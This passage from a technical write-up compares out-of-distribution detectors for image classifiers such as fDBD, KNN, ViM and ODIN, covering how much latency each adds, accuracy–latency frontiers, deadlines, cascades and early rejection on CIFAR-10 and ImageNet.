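The same ImageNet table also lists fDBD as faster than softmax confidence (MSP), at 6.81 ms against 7.04 ms, although fDBD does more work after the forward pass. This happens because Liu and Qin timed fDBD themselves but copied the MSP time from Sun and colleagues, so the two times can't be used to compare the speed of the two scores.

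### Percentages depend on the network

KNN adds 1.42 ms to the inference time of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and 3.27 ms to that of an ImageNet ResNet-50. The percentage increase is larger on CIFAR-10 (268% against 46%) because the classifier alone takes 0.53 ms there, compared with 7.04 ms on ImageNet.

Detectors that work on features the network has already computed add about the same number of milliseconds for any network with the same number of features, so the added time is a smaller percentage of a slower network's inference time. Detectors that run the network again, such as ODIN, take longer when the network is slower. On the T4, switching from the ResNet-18 to the DenseNet raised ODIN's added time from 0.81 to 2.17 ms and lowered KNN's from 1.42 to 0.99 ms.

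A detector that adds a small percentage to the latency of a large network can therefore add a larger percentage on CIFAR-10. Guglielmo and Masana propose RAS, which sorts an image's features by size, replaces each with the average value that ID images have at that rank, and then computes the energy. On their ImageNet ResNet-18, RAS took 19.52 ms per batch, 6% more than the 18.39 ms for energy alone. The CIFAR-10 version of the network also has 512 features to sort but needs less than a third of the arithmetic. If its forward pass is faster in proportion, the same extra 1.13 ms would add about 20%.

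RAS gains little on CIFAR-10 for the time it takes. On the OpenOOD networks, it raised energy's average AUROC from 90.00% to 90.24% and lowered the OOD-positive FPR95 from 48.2% to 40.2%, which is still worse than plain MSP's 37.2%. RAS does better than SCALE (85.18% AUROC) and needs no tuning.

Latency also depends on how a detector is implemented. In the same test, DICE took 1.51 times as long as energy. DICE removes some of the last layer's weights, but an operator could do this once during setup and then run the layer as usual, with almost no added time.

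### The accuracy–latency frontier

It is safest to compare detectors that the same people timed on the same machine, as Liu and Qin did for seven detectors on their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. A detector is on the accuracy–latency frontier if no other detector is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. FPR95 in this table counts in-distribution (ID) images as positive.

| Detector | Added time | FPR95 | AUROC | On the frontier |
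|---|---|---|---|---|
| fDBD | 0.00 ms | 31.09% | 94.20% | Yes |
| Energy | 0.00 ms | 44.88% | 91.83% | No |
| MSP | 0.00 ms | 60.78% | 90.14% | No |
| ViM | 0.17 ms | 32.24% | 94.05% | No |
| ODIN | 0.81 ms | 42.72% | 91.94% | No |
| KNN | 1.42 ms | 33.66% | 94.15% | No |
| MDS, several layers | 2.30 ms | 36.35% | 86.99% | No |

fDBD is the whole frontier, because it adds no measurable time and has the best accuracy by both measures. But its lead in AUROC over KNN and ViM is small enough for another training run to reverse. If KNN and ViM had each scored 0.2 points higher, both would be on the frontier by AUROC. KNN is in fact on it with the DenseNet, where it has the best AUROC and FPR95. It is also on it by AUROC with the contrastively trained ResNet-18, where it reaches 97.86% and fDBD 97.60%.

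The next table keeps the added times but takes the accuracies from the OpenOOD networks and their six OOD sets. It also includes NCI, which the same authors timed on a T4 in their neural-collapse paper. FPR95 now counts OOD images as positive.

| Detector | Added time | AUROC | FPR95 | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.00 ms | 90.00% | 48.24% | By AUROC |
| MSP | 0.00 ms | 89.83% | 37.21% | By FPR95 |
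| fDBD | 0.00 ms | 89.36% | 45.54% | No |
| NCI | 0.01 ms | 90.46% | 36.27% | By both |
| ViM | 0.17 ms | 91.88% | 31.65% | By both |
| ODIN | 0.81 ms | 86.26% | 63.81% | No |
| KNN | 1.42 ms | 92.18% | 27.52% | By both |

fDBD drops out, while ViM and KNN join. An operator can now gain accuracy by accepting more latency, which the first table gave no reason to do. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector stays off the AUROC frontier, with an average of about 69%, and ODIN is both slower and less accurate than ViM.

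This second frontier combines results from two separate experiments. The times should carry over fairly well, because both experiments used a ResNet-18 with 512 features and the same number of training images. The accuracies are less certain. Stoica and colleagues found fDBD about as accurate as KNN on what appear to be the same networks, so fDBD's low score may come from a faulty run. If they are right, fDBD returns to the frontier, and KNN's place there depends on a difference smaller than the benchmark's error.

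Single-layer Mahalanobis distance was not timed in this test, but it would be off the frontier at any speed, because MSP is better on both measures (89.83% against 87.88% AUROC, and 37.2% against 38.1% FPR95) and adds no latency. RMDS, the relative version of Mahalanobis distance, has an FPR95 of 29.86%, between those of ViM and KNN, so it belongs on the frontier by FPR95 if it adds less than 1.42 ms. It probably does, since SSD+, another single-layer Mahalanobis detector, took 1.12 ms in total on the T4, about 0.6 ms more than the classifier.

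Normalised MSP could change the frontier more. On the OpenOOD networks it is more accurate than ViM and nearly matches KNN, and it needs about as much arithmetic as NCI. If it also adds about 0.01 ms, NCI and ViM would drop off the frontier. KNN would then improve on normalised MSP by 0.17 points of AUROC and 0.3 points of FPR95, while adding 1.4 ms. FOLD has a higher AUROC than KNN (92.46%) and, judging by its ImageNet timing, should also be fast. Timing normalised MSP and FOLD on the T4 alongside KNN would show whether KNN stays on the frontier.

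### A hard time limit

When a result is useless after a deadline, the operator can discard every detector that misses the deadline and choose the most accurate one left. With a limit of 1 ms per image on the T4, that would be fDBD in the first table and ViM in the second.

The time limit matters more when more images share it. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 ms for each. If the system crops every visible object and classifies the crops in batches, the T4 can process 62 crops in that time with the classifier alone, 47 with ViM and 17 with KNN. If the system classifies only one image per picture, most detectors fit easily within the limit.

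Whether a detector meets a time limit can also depend on the device. With a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the single-image times in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* add up to about 20 ms for ODIN on the GTX 1080 Ti and 273 ms on the CPU. ODIN would therefore meet a 33 ms limit on the GPU but take about eight times the limit on the CPU.

The time limit applies to the slowest images, not the average, so an operator should time many images at the batch size the system will use and check a high percentile, such as the time within which 99.9% of images finish.

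### A price per millisecond

Without a deadline, latency is just an expense, since a slower detector needs more hardware for the same number of images. The slower detector is worth using if

price of time × extra time per image < cost of an error × errors avoided per image.

On the OpenOOD networks, with thresholds that catch 95% of OOD images, ViM rejects 31.65% of in-distribution images and KNN rejects 27.52%. In a set of 10,000 images of which 100 are OOD, KNN raises about 409 fewer false alarms than ViM. KNN takes 1.25 ms longer per image, or 12.5 seconds in total, which is 31 ms of GPU time for each false alarm avoided.

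If each false alarm takes ten seconds of a person's time, KNN is clearly worth using. If a false alarm only triggers a second model that runs for 20 ms on the same GPU, ViM is the better choice. Compared with normalised MSP, KNN would take about 445 ms longer for each false alarm avoided, and this estimate depends on a 0.3-point difference that may be due to chance.

The same calculation works for missed OOD images, but it requires the ID-positive FPR95 and an estimate of how common OOD images are. An operator rarely has that estimate before deployment.

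### Sending only doubtful images to the slow detector

A cascade scores every image with a fast detector and uses a slow one only where the fast score is inconclusive. The operator sets two cut-offs. The system accepts images above the upper one, rejects images below the lower one, and passes those in between to the slow detector. If the fast detector adds no time and passes on a share q of the images, then

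average time = classifier's time + q × slow detector's added time.

With energy as the fast detector and 20% of images passed on to KNN, the average latency is 0.53 + 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.81 ms, compared with 1.95 ms for running KNN on every image. The KNN search can reuse the features from the first forward pass. The worst case is still 1.95 ms, because an image passed on to KNN goes through both stages. A cascade therefore reduces the average latency of a slow detector but doesn't help it meet a hard deadline.

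Batching weakens the benefit further. If each image has a 20% chance of being doubtful, a batch of 200 practically always contains at least one. The whole batch then waits for the slow detector unless the system returns the other results first.

The share of doubtful images can also rise suddenly, for example in fog or in a place unlike the training data. If most images are doubtful, the average time climbs towards 1.95 ms, and a system with only enough hardware for the usual 20% would fall behind.

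A cascade can't correct its fast detector's mistakes outside the doubtful range. Suppose that of 1,000 OOD images, 100 score above the upper cut-off and are accepted, 300 score below the lower one and are rejected, and 600 fall in between and go to KNN. If KNN rejects 70% of the 600, the system accepts the other 180 as well as the first 100, or 28% in total. Even with a perfect second stage, it would accept 10%. The fast detector should therefore rarely give OOD images a very high score.

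False alarms from both stages also count toward the same limit. If the two stages together must accept 95% of ID images, the fast detector might reject 2% of them and KNN another 3%. A KNN threshold that rejects 5% of all ID images on its own would therefore be too strict.

### Rejecting images before the network has finished

Early rejection saves time on images that are obviously OOD by stopping the network partway through. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Halt the Hallucination*, place two checks inside the network:

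1. After the first layers, a fixed filter measures how sharply values change between neighbouring positions. The system rejects an image if the result lies outside the range found for ID images. Noise has many sharp changes, and handwritten digits have few.
2. At a middle layer, the system compares the direction of the features with a stored average direction for each class and rejects images that match none of them well.

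Only images that pass both checks reach the final classifier. Peng and colleagues report a 32% reduction in the average number of arithmetic operations per image.

On CIFAR-10 the method had an average FPR95 of 12.93% and an average AUROC of 97.15% over six OOD sets, none of them near-OOD. PALM, a training method, had an average FPR95 of 13.08% and was within one percentage point of the method on every set, so the method appears to run on a network trained with PALM. The six FPR95 entries for KNN with contrastive training average 12.30%. The early checks thus don't seem to reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they don't improve it much either.

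With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, the average FPR95 fell from 33.58% for PALM to 22.84%. The largest drop was on handwritten digits, from 34.46% to 0.05%. With CIFAR-10, the FPR95 on digits hardly changed (2.95% and 2.99%), which is strange because the first filter should respond in much the same way to photographs from both datasets.

How much computation early rejection saves depends on how many images it stops. If a share r of images stop after a fraction f of the network, then

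saving = r × (1 − f) − the work of the checks.

A 32% saving therefore requires more than 32% of images to stop early. A benchmark can reach this easily because its OOD images can outnumber the valid ones. SVHN alone has 26,032 test images, while CIFAR-10 has 10,000. In a stream with 1% OOD images, where the checks also stop 2% of valid ones, the saving can't exceed about 3%, and two thirds of it would come from discarding valid images. Every image that passes takes slightly longer, because the checks add work to the full forward pass.
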